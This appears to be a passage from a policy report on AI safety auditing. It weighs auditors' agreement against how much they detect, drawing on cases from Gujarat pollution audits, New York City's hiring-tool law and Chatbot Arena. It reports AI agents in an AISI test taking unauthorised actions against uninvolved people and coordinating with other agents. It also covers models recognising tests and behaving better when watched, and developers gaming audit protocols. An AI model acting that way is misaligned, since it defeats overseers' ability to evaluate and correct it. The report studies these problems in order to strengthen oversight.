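| Model | Runs with unauthorised action | Chance of seeing it in 5 runs | Chance of seeing it in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven together | 10 of 122 | 35% | 92% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 69% | Over 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 13% | 58% |

The other five models had 44 clean runs between them, or about nine each. That is weak evidence of good behaviour, since a model as badly behaved as Mythos 5 would get through nine runs cleanly 12% of the time. The runs also differed in difficulty. In some, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules.

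The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. In the extreme case, a single run would have set off all the others. If the chance of such a first run is 1 in 122, then 30 runs would include one 22% of the time, compared with 92% in the simple calculation.

The formula also assumes that the auditor notices the behaviour when it happens. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but AISI discovered them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. If an auditor recognises only half of such runs, her chance of catching at least one in 30 runs falls from 92% to 72%. She could recover some of that loss by reading transcripts more carefully instead of running more tests.

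The number of runs needed to detect rarer behaviour quickly becomes impractical. An auditor needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 100 attempts, and about 3,000 for something that happens once in 1,000, which a popular model could still do many times a day.

### Checking New York's employers twice

One comparison comes from the enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144, not from an experiment. The law requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias and to give certain notices, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. In December 2025, the State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement covering July 2023 to June 2025, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

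The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144*. If all 17 were real and included the city's one, the city had found at most 6% of them. But the gap could be smaller than it looks, because the 17 were only potential violations and the Comptroller's staff were there to check the city's work, much like the federal inspectors who revisited nursing homes.

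DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and the compliance reviews inaccurate. N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144* adds the criticism that the city didn't use the technical staff it had available. Employers must publish a summary of each bias audit, so a reviewer can check at least part of their compliance without special access. More careful reviews by people with the right skills might have closed much of the gap. Neither review tested whether the hiring tools discriminated.

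### What depth costs

The sandbagging auditors spent an average of 48 person-hours per model and looked for only one kind of flaw. A full audit covers many kinds, and an audit at even the lowest AI Assurance Level takes weeks to months. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* estimates that evaluators would need more than 20 business days to use white-box methods.

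Expert auditors are also scarce. Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough of them for statistically meaningful results, which is partly why it built automated ones. These save some human time, but one agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours also produced many suspicious transcripts that somebody had to read. If several audit firms relied on the same agent, their findings might also agree mainly because it missed the same problems each time, just as Astra's three runs all missed the same flaw.

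Deep access exposes trade secrets and personal data, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers may see it as a security risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also propose having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share. Either arrangement would make it harder for a second auditor to examine the same evidence, so readers would be less likely to learn whether two auditors agree.

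Realistic tests can also do damage. AISI turned on internet access and turned off the cyber filters to measure what the models could do, and its agents then targeted people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says several cases came close to causing it. It now plans tighter network controls and monitoring during each test, while trying to keep the tests realistic.

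## Does the trade-off hold when AI developers prepare for the audit?

When a developer knows what an audit will check, it can prepare so that every auditor who follows the protocol records a pass. The auditors then agree, but their agreement is no longer evidence of safety, because an unsafe developer that prepared well gets the same result as a safe one.

The earlier example of two auditors and 50 harms shows how this affects the trade-off. The developer has read the protocol, which sends both auditors to the same half of the company. That half contains 25 of the harms, and each auditor finds 80% of the harms in the area she searches.

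| What the developer does | Harms left | Found by an auditor who follows the protocol | Found by an auditor who picks her own half at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Fixes the 25 harms the protocol covers | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| Moves those 25 harms to the other half | 50 | 0 | 20 |

A developer could "move" a harm by running a risky experiment on an internal model that the protocol leaves out, for example.

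Once the developer has prepared for the audit, an auditor who follows the protocol finds nothing, and so does a second auditor who follows the same protocol. Auditors who pick their own halves agree as little as before, but now only they find anything.

A developer that fixes the 25 harms makes its systems safer, but auditors using the protocol can't distinguish it from a developer that only moved the harms elsewhere. The case for a known protocol therefore depends on how developers prepare.

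### Choosing a model that does well on the test

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by public vote. A user types a question, compares answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking. Their data end in April 2025, so the site's rules may have changed since.

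Picking the best of 27 scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. A second test of the published model would probably reveal the inflation, because the score would drop.

Repeating a test would not reveal that a model had been tuned for it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Repeating that test would confirm the higher figure. Some of the gain may be a real improvement in answering the questions people ask, but a test drawn from the same source can't show how much of it carries over to other work. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects that are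 popular on the arena ranking.

A developer could use the same method on a safety protocol. Suppose one in ten versions of its AI system reliably passes the protocol for reasons unrelated to safety. A developer that privately tries 27 versions then has a 94% chance of finding at least one that passes, and every outside auditor who tests that version will pass it too.

### Leaked questions

Models can also do well on a test because they have seen the answers. This can happen even when the developer isn't trying to cheat, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where test questions often end up.

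Answers can also leak during the test. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online. It later corrected the results in the model's system card (the report published with it) after an improved detection method flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in an unintended way in one version of the test. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and ran those questions again. The model still got eight right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. But a developer can correct only the leaks it detects, and in another version of the test the original detection method had missed three.

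Leaks can make a model look more dangerous than it is if it has seen the answers to a hacking test, or safer than it is if it has learned to refuse the particular questions in a refusal test. For example, if a model was trained on 150 of the 200 dangerous questions on a list, it might refuse all 150 but only 60% of questions it hasn't seen. Every auditor who uses the list would then report that the model refuses 90% of dangerous questions, while an auditor who writes her own questions would get about 60%. Her result would look unreliable because it differs from the others, even though it is the accurate figure for new questions.

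### Staying out of the audit

New York City's hiring-tool law, Local Law 144, shows that an organisation can also prepare by deciding that the audit doesn't apply to it. The law requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects people in one race or sex category divided by the rate for the most-selected category. If a tool selects 24% of women and 30% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8.

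*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that employers have full discretion to decide whether the law covers them. Employers published only 19 audits linked to the law in its first six months. When an employer has published no audit, a job applicant can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has concluded that it is exempt.

The penalties do little to discourage silence. They start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), and increase for later ones. City officials found one problem in their reviews where the State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones. If a reviewed employer in breach had a 1 in 17 chance of being caught, it would expect to lose about $29 from a first fine. The expected loss would be lower still if the employer might never be reviewed.

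This kind of avoidance can produce perfect agreement among the audits that remain. Suppose 100 employers use hiring tools, and 30 of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If those 30 employers decide that the law doesn't cover them, only the other 70 publish audits, all with ratios of 0.8 or higher. A second auditor could recalculate all 70 and agree with every one, but the audits would have missed all 30 tools with low ratios.

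Even an employer that commissions an audit has some room to influence it. Cen and Alur note that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence she collects or how she interprets it. In some circumstances, the auditor can also use data from other organisations' use of the tool. The resulting ratio could be accurate for those organisations' applicants but wrong for the employer's own.

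### Models that recognise a test

AI models can distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. Given one record of a test and one of ordinary use, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best model 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones from the same company.

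These figures measure whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it does so unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result. Counting how often models mention being tested would miss cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In the second case, an audit could make the model look more dangerous than it is.

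If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, auditors can agree with each other more often while detecting fewer problems. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. Two auditors run 30 tests each, and each reports a problem if she sees any misbehaviour.

| Tests the model recognises | Chance that an auditor sees the problem | Chance that two auditors reach the same verdict | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
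|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 66% | About 60 |
| 90% | 14% | 76% | About 600 |
| 98% | 3% | 94% | About 3,000 |

Agreement increases only because both auditors miss the problem more often. Overlap falls from 65% to about 1.5%, which is a correct warning, as it was with the planted flaws.

A model may recognize a test even if its developer never meant to deceive anyone. Volkswagen wrote software to detect its test, but an AI developer may only have trained its model on text that describes safety tests, or on exercises that resemble them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge of evaluations gained in training may make models behave more safely even when they never mention being tested. This is a real improvement if it lasts in real use, but if it appears only in tests, the audit result is as misleading as if the developer had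 cheated deliberately, and a fine would not deter a developer that didn't know about the problem.

Developers and auditors already treat a model's awareness of being tested as a limit on what tests can prove. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. According to a forum comment in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research said it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model was strongly aware of being tested.

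### Auditing a company that can change its answers

Computer scientists have tried to work out how many questions an auditor needs to ask if the company may change its answers. Most of this research concerns a simple case in which a model accepts or rejects applicants and the auditor wants to know the *fairness gap*, the difference between the acceptance rates of two groups.

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) considered a company that passes the audit and then switches to another model. They assumed that the new model must give the same answers to the auditor's questions, since otherwise she could catch the company by asking again. They also assumed that she knows what type of model the company uses. They call an audit *manipulation-proof* if every model of that type that fits the audited answers has nearly the same fairness gap.

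Random sampling doesn't guarantee this. An auditor who wants to measure the gap to within 5 percentage points needs on the order of 1/0.05² = 400 random questions. If one group has 800 people and the model can treat each person separately, 400 of them remain unchecked. The company can then change that group's acceptance rate by up to 50 points without contradicting any of the answers.

Knowing the type of model can help enormously. Suppose the model ranks 1,000 applicants by a score and accepts everyone above a cut-off. The auditor asks about the person in the middle, then about the middle of whichever half must contain the cut-off, and so on. After ten questions she knows exactly where the cut-off is, and the company can't change anyone's result without contradicting an answer or using a different type of model. For a weighted score with *d* inputs, and under favourable conditions, the number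 of questions grows roughly as:

*d* × log(1/*ε*)

Here *ε* is the error the auditor will accept. With ten inputs and an error of one percentage point, the auditor needs about 46 questions, compared with 10,000 for random sampling (both figures leave out constant factors).

Most of this advantage disappears with flexible models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a model can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions gives a better guarantee than random sampling. One answer then reveals nothing about the next. If the auditor checks a share *f* of each group, the models that fit her results have fairness gaps spread over a range of:

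2 × (1 − *f*)

The widest possible range is 2, from accepting only one group to accepting only the other. Checking 10% of each group reduces it to 1.8. To reduce it to 0.1, she would have to check 95% of each group.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness a company could add after the audit even if the auditor chose her questions as well as possible. When the two groups are the same size, the increase is:

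(*N* − *B*) / *s*

*N* is the number of people whose results the company could change to widen the gap, *B* is the number the auditor checks, and *s* is the size of each group. If two groups of 500 each have half their members accepted, the gap starts at zero. The company could widen it by accepting the 250 rejected people in one group and rejecting the 250 accepted people in the other, so *N* is 500. The last column of the table uses their formula for an auditor who must check equal numbers from each group and also use that sample to measure the current gap to within 5 points.

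| People checked | Gap the company can create if the auditor checks the best people to pin down | Gap it can create if her sample must also be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 points | 90 points |
| 250 | 50 points | 74 points |
| 400 | 20 points | 58 points |

A sample that accurately describes the current model therefore does less to prevent later changes. These are worst cases, since a real company would have little reason to accept everyone in one group and nobody in the other. In Verma and colleagues' experiments, companies had much less room to change their models undetected. When the company had to use a simple statistical model to predict reoffending, checking more than about 50 people left it very little room to do so.

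All of these results assume that the auditor gets honest answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, the company recognises every question from the auditor, gives her false answers and treats ordinary users differently. Asking again doesn't help, because she gets the same false answers. Her only defence is to know some of the correct answers already.

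They proved that this defence fails if the company knows what she will compare its answers with. The company can then find and submit a set of answers that would look both fair and plausible to her, as long as one exists. This is close to a formal version of the argument against a published protocol, although the proof depends on the company spotting every question.

If the auditor keeps her reference answers private, faking becomes riskier, because the company must change some of its answers to look fair and she may notice if enough of the changes are wrong. In experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, models that hadn't been manipulated had error rates of about 10% to 20%, so a few extra errors were hard to spot, and companies could hide fairness gaps of 10 to 20 points. The audits ranged from 100 to 5,000 questions. When the task was easy (deciding whether a person in a photo was smiling),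 the gap a company could hide shrank to zero as the audit grew. In the other three settings, some unfairness stayed hidden however many questions the auditor asked.

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) considered a company that falsifies only some answers, depending on what the auditor seems to have found. They proved that the auditor can still measure unfairness, with some extra questions, if the chance of a false answer stays below one half. In a simplified case, the company reverses each yes or no at random with probability *p*, and the auditor observes the true gap between groups multiplied by 1 − 2*p*. At *p* = 0.4, a 20-point gap looks like 4 points, and the auditor needs about 25 times as many questions to measure it equally well. At *p* = 0.5, the observed gap is zero on average, whatever the true gap is.

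None of these proofs covers a chatbot that writes free text. But large language models are very flexible, so they are more like the models that Godinot and colleagues found hard to audit than like a simple cut-off score. Most safety questions also have a shorter list of correct answers than smiles do.

### Does a deeper audit escape the problem?

Access to more than a model's answers should help auditors. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) considers a model that behaves dangerously only in conditions that are rare in testing but common in use. One example is a self-driving car that testers seldom take out in snow. If it snows on 1 in 10,000 test trips, an auditor needs about 30,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing the car in snow at least once. A customer in a cold region might drive in snow on half their trips.

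Srivastava then gives the auditor a tool that reads the model's internals to detect the dangerous state. If the tool is right 90% of the time in both states, his formula shows that about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate the risk to within 5 points with 95% confidence, however rare snow is in testing.

The comparison is weaker evidence for internal access than it looks, because Srivastava's auditor with internal access can also sample trips from real use and the other auditor can't. If the other auditor could see whether each real trip went wrong, about 740 trips would be enough, according to a standard formula that Srivastava also uses. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing real use. That is hard to arrange at an AI company, where records of real use are customers' private conversations. Even METR's team inside Anthropic can't see customer data.

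Developers can also prepare for a deep audit. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers grant access to non-public information, they usually do so through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They can also substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A developer could schedule the audit for after a risky project ends, or choose an auditor it expects to be lenient.

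Even after giving an auditor access, the developer decides which records exist for her to read. Suppose it has one serious incident a month. The auditor can find 12 incidents if the developer keeps a year of logs, but only about one if it deletes them after 30 days. In the second case, two honest auditors will agree that the company has few incidents. The developer could also move sensitive discussions from written messages to meetings, or rehearse staff before interviews. Rehearsed staff would give every auditor the same account, so auditors would agree more, just as nursing-home inspectors do when they read the same well-kept chart.

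Interviews, record checks and leads chosen during the visit are harder for a developer to prepare for than a list of known questions. To mislead the auditor, a developer with fifty engineers would need all of them to remember the same story, and their code, messages and computing records would have to fit it. An auditor who chooses her leads during the visit may also ask about something nobody rehearsed. Missing records are easier to detect than a model tuned for the audit, if the auditor treats a gap in the logs as a finding instead of assuming that nothing happened.

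Keeping the tests secret makes auditors less likely to agree. If two auditors put the same 50 questions to a model that always gives the same answers, they get the same score. If each writes her own 50 questions and the model fails 10% of all such questions, their scores can easily differ by up to 12 percentage points by chance alone. With 500 questions each, the difference falls to about 4 points. Larger tests can therefore recover much of the lost agreement, as long as the two sets are equally difficult. If neither auditor publishes her questions, readers have to trust that they are.

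A secret test may also not stay secret. When an auditor sends questions through the developer's servers, the developer can record them and train its next model to answer them well. If a second auditor uses the same questions, that model may score better because the first audit revealed them.

### When known standards help

A developer can't work towards a standard it has never seen, so secrecy also prevents some honest repairs. The example of 50 harms gives a rough idea of how many repairs a known protocol must produce to be worthwhile. An auditor who picks her own half finds 20 harms on average, which leaves 30 if the developer repairs those. A known protocol that covers 25 harms leaves fewer than 30 only if the developer really fixes more than 80% of those 25. If the protocol's author knew where the harms were and covered 35, the developer would have to fix only 57%. Both percentages would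 be higher if fear of a secret audit also led the developer to make repairs.

A requirement that is hard to fake, such as one that two people approve any copying of a model's weights, is a good candidate for publication. An auditor can test it by trying to copy the weights without a second person's approval. The developer could switch the control off after she leaves, but an unannounced visit later would probably reveal this. A list of dangerous questions is a poor candidate because the developer could train the model to refuse only those questions.

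Many requirements fall between these extremes. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues observe that a company would fake fairness with the same methods used to repair an unfair model. A lender could cheat by applying the correction only to the auditor's questions, and the auditor would see exactly the same answers as if the lender had complied by applying it to all its customers. Publishing the fairness standard is reasonable if the auditor can get a sample of decisions from customers and compare it with what the lender told her. Without such a sample, a pass shows only that the lender can give the answers a fair model would give.

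## Can an audit regime secure both agreement and detection?

How well a protocol works depends partly on who hires the auditor and whether anyone checks her work. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where pollution auditors reported very similar results across factories, and many of those results were false.

### Readings just below the limit

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit yearly audits by a firm that the plant hires and pays. Auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure a set list of pollutants and report in a standard format. On paper, the scheme had strong safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose her certificate.

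In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 of these plants over two years, alongside their inspection trial with the same regulator. To check whether the ordinary system worked, they sent independent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements without warning. The table compares the auditors' and engineers' readings for airborne particles at plants under the ordinary system.

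| Particle reading | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 93% | 41% |
| Just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

Two of these auditors would usually have agreed. Even if each had invented her results and passed 93% of plants at random, they would have given the same verdict on 87%. But an auditor and a back-checker could have agreed on at most 48% of plants, the 41% that really passed plus the 7% that the auditor failed.

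Other pollutants showed the same pattern. Across all of them, 55.7% of back-checks were within the limit, compared with 84.5% of auditors' readings.

Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and they did not pay enough for an honest one. They reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably took no measurements and wrote down a figure slightly under the limit, which looked less suspicious than a very low one.

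Plants knew when auditors would visit but not when back-checks would happen, so some may have polluted less while the auditor was there. This can't explain most of the gap between the two sets of readings, because the gap shrank by about 80% when the researchers changed the auditors' incentives but kept the visits scheduled.

### Changing who chose, paid and checked the auditor

For about half of the plants, Duflo and colleagues made four changes:

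- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

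Auditors under the new rules were 81% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining. Some false reporting probably remained, because 39% of particle readings were still just within the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

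About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less, on average, than plants in the comparison group. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group increased the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

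The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the plants that cut back were the dirtiest ones. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when they found it at under one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits thus seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result had serious consequences.

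Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300 per plant. They tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this incentive helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The changes probably depended on one another. For example, a higher fee without back-checks would have let auditors earn more for the same false reports.

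The formula for accuracy pay is worth copying. For each pollutant, it calculated:

gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

It then averaged the gaps, so readings that were too high could cancel out readings that were too low. The formula therefore mostly penalized bias rather than variance, which was sensible because emissions can change in ten days. AI models also vary from run to run, so a regulator that fined auditors for every mismatch with a re-audit would partly be fining them for chance variation.

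The trial has two important limits as a guide to AI audits. The reform made auditors more honest about the listed pollutants, but it could not reveal unlisted ones because back-checkers measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors. Roughly 30% of plants also filed no audit each year, and the reform made no clear difference to that.

### Selecting, paying and accrediting auditors

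In every third-party audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) also includes government inspectors and finds much more variety. For example, public agencies inspect nursing homes, while private parties check children's toys. Whether the auditor is public or private usually determines whether the audited company pays. Public agencies have limited staff, so they more often choose targets based on complaints or estimated risk than inspect everyone.

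Nearly all the systems in their survey have specific standards for auditors to apply. Unlike AI auditing, all of them also give auditors some access to confidential information. Raji and colleagues argue that AI audits also need auditors who are selected and paid independently, and rules about what happens to the findings. They describe how HireVue, a hiring company, controlled the publication of an audit it had paid for, which led to conflicting accounts of what the auditor had found.

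Other sectors also accredit auditors, which helps keep out incompetent ones. But Gujarat's audit teams had certificates too, and degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering. Accreditation can show that an auditor knows how to measure pollution, but not that she will report what she measures.

A ban on paying auditors by result has a similar weakness. Suppose an AI auditor earns $500,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for another five years. Her fee this year does not depend on her findings, but a harsh report could still cost her $2.5 million if the developer replaces her. Random assignment removes that threat because the developer no longer chooses its auditor.

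Assigning AI auditors at random would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the trial's first year. There are few AI auditors, and a team that specialises in biological weapons might be assigned to a developer whose main problem is computer security. A new auditor also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. But the medical-device inspections suggest that familiarity may make an inspector less effective, so an auditor should not stay with the same company indefinitely.

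### A common core with room for leads

A fixed protocol can miss a serious harm for years. The standards institute NIST regularly tests face-recognition software from many companies, but according to Raji and colleagues, it did not measure differences between demographic groups until after an outside audit called *Gender Shades*. Until then, it had missed that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

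A company can also use a narrow test to distract from other problems. The face-recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate" under a method from the ACLU, a civil liberties group. This claim did not address the lawsuits over how Clearview had collected its photos.

One remedy is to have every auditor search a few of the same areas, the common core, and spend the rest of her time following leads. In this example, the earlier company's 50 harms are spread evenly over ten areas. Each auditor has time to search five areas and finds 80% of the harms in each. In the last column, the company knows which areas are in the core and moves its harms into the others.

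| Areas in the common core | Overlap between two auditors | Harms the two find together | Harms one auditor finds if the developer moves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 32 | 20 |
| Two | 33% | 30 | 15 |
| Five | 67% | 24 | 0 |

A core of two areas raises overall agreement only a little. But overlap inside the core is still 67%, so readers can compare companies on those areas if auditors report the core separately. An auditor also still finds 15 harms when the developer games the core.

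Nobody seems to have tested this division of time directly. The closest case is the newer American nursing-home inspection method, which combines scripted interviews with follow-up investigations and had mixed results. The main drawback is that time spent on the core leaves less for following leads, so a core that grew every year would gradually turn into the long rulebook that American inspectors could not finish.

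### Questions from a hidden pool

Auditors can keep a core's content unpredictable and still agree on its results. Suppose they share a secret pool of 1,000 equally difficult questions, and each auditor draws 200 at random. If a model fails 10% of the pool, two auditors' measured failure rates will usually be within about 5 percentage points of each other.

The pool becomes less useful, though, as the developer records the questions it receives. After three audits, the developer would have seen about 49% of the pool. If it trained the model to pass all of those questions, a fourth auditor would measure a failure rate of about 5%, half the true rate for new questions.

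She could detect this by comparing the model's failures on old and new questions. Of her 200 questions, the model would fail none of the 98 that earlier auditors had used and about 10 of the 102 new ones. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Auditors should therefore record which questions they have used and replace them regularly. They could publish the retired questions so that outsiders can judge their quality.

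The back-checks in Gujarat offer some support for this design, since auditors there knew the odds of a check but could not predict which readings it would cover. The drawback is the work of writing new questions and keeping them secret. Random selection should not stop an auditor from asking about something suspicious, as it did when nursing-home inspectors ignored a complaint because the resident was not in their sample. Auditors can add questions of this kind and score them separately.

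### Two auditors who share one area

Hiring two auditors is the most direct way to measure agreement, but having both examine everything wastes much of the second one's time. They could instead divide the company and overlap in one place. With the same 50 harms in ten areas:

| How the two auditors divide their time | Harms they find together | Harms in areas that both search |
|---|---|---|
| Both search the same five areas | 24 | 25 |
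| Each picks five areas at random | 32 | 12.5 on average |
| They split all ten areas | 40 | 0 |
| Five areas each, with one in common | About 37 | 5 |

Auditors find the most harms when they split all ten areas among themselves, but this gives no evidence of whether they would agree. If they all audit one area and split the rest, they find about three fewer harms but can compare their findings in the shared area and make a rough capture-recapture estimate. Five harms are too few to measure agreement well, so a regulator would need to combine results from several audits.

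Each auditor should submit her findings before she sees the other's. They can then discuss the differences and remove false alarms, and readers can still see how much the original findings differed. The auditors should also keep the shared area secret from the developer.

Even two full audits would not be very expensive for a large developer. At the top estimate for the lowest AI Assurance Level, two would cost $1.2 million, or 0.24% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. The shortage of qualified auditors and the developer's reluctance to show its secrets to a second team are bigger obstacles.

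### Calibration against known answers

Discussion between auditors can improve both agreement and detection, as King County's peer-review trial suggests. It can also lead a group to adopt the wrong standard, as may have happened when Dutch inspectors rated cases more consistently but too harshly.

AI auditors can check whether they agree on wrong verdicts by practising on a mix of harmless models and models in which researchers have planted flaws. They can then compare their verdicts with the right answers as well as with each other's. This will show when three auditors all miss the same flaw or all flag the same harmless model.

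Auditors should probably calibrate how they score findings more than where they search. King County's inspectors often saw the same food risk but recorded it differently, and that inconsistency has no benefit. But a joint training programme that taught everyone the same search routine would lose what auditors gain by looking in different places. The programme would also take time from audits, and it would need a steady supply of new practice models because auditors would remember the old ones.

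### Re-auditing a sample

The results from Gujarat are the strongest evidence for having an overseer repeat part of an auditor's work. The method suits a market with many audits. If each audit has a one-in-five chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies one will probably get away with it. But if she falsifies all 15 audits that a Gujarat team could do in a year, there is a 96% chance that at least one will be checked.

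An AI auditor might do only one or two large audits a year, so an overseer would do better to sample claims within each audit. For example, if a report rests on 100 checkable claims, the overseer could recheck 20 at random.

| False claims among the 100 | Chance of checking at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 10 | 90% |

Random checks catch careless or habitual misreporting much better than they catch a single important lie. The overseer could always check the few claims the verdict depends on, and choose the other claims to check at random so that the auditor can't predict them.

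Rechecking auditors' work may also need to have consequences for them if it is to improve audits. Federal teams re-inspected a share of American nursing homes every year, yet the rate at which state teams missed serious deficiencies showed no clear trend. In Gujarat, the checks eventually affected auditors' pay. The two programmes differ too much to prove that pay explains their different results, but an overseer who rechecks claims and does nothing with the results gives auditors little reason to improve.

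Re-audits also have to be quick, because a developer may change a model within weeks and leave the overseer testing a different version. Keeping a frozen copy of the tested version, with its software and settings, would solve most of this problem. An overseer who only rechecks reported claims, as the Gujarat engineers did, will miss anything the auditor never examined, so she would also need to search some areas afresh.

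### What current laws require

The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the California and New York laws, except that it alone requires independent audits. The requirement begins in 2028 and applies to developers that have revenue above $500 million and build the most computationally intensive models.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to check each year whether a developer has met its obligations, which include following a safety framework that the developer wrote itself. The developer therefore sets much of the standard it is audited against, and two auditors could easily agree that it had followed a weak framework. But the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which leaves more room for judgment.

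The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The developer can't make payment depend on the results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other, but the audit provisions don't limit how many years the same auditor can return. The auditor therefore still has an incentive to please the client, the same incentive that corrupted Gujarat's audits.

The auditor is entitled to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking, which would make a re-audit harder. The provisions also do not explicitly include a right to run new tests on a model.

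California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them. SB 813, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), legislators dropped an earlier version's requirement that the state develop standards for how auditors assess AI systems. The final law directs the agency to promote consistency and comparability where practicable, which is much weaker than requiring a shared protocol.

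The other law, AB 1405, covers audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct them. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Auditors who claim that their protocols are accurate, reliable or valid must also describe the basis for the claim. This could produce some of the first public data on agreement between AI auditors, though the requirement doesn't apply to auditors who make no such claim.

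| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, yearly from 2028 if large | No | Not under this law |
| Fixed protocol | No, only general auditing standards | No, auditors propose methods | No, only industry standards where available |
| Guaranteed access | To necessary materials | No | No, but the report must state any important gaps |
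| Limit on advance notice | No | No | No |
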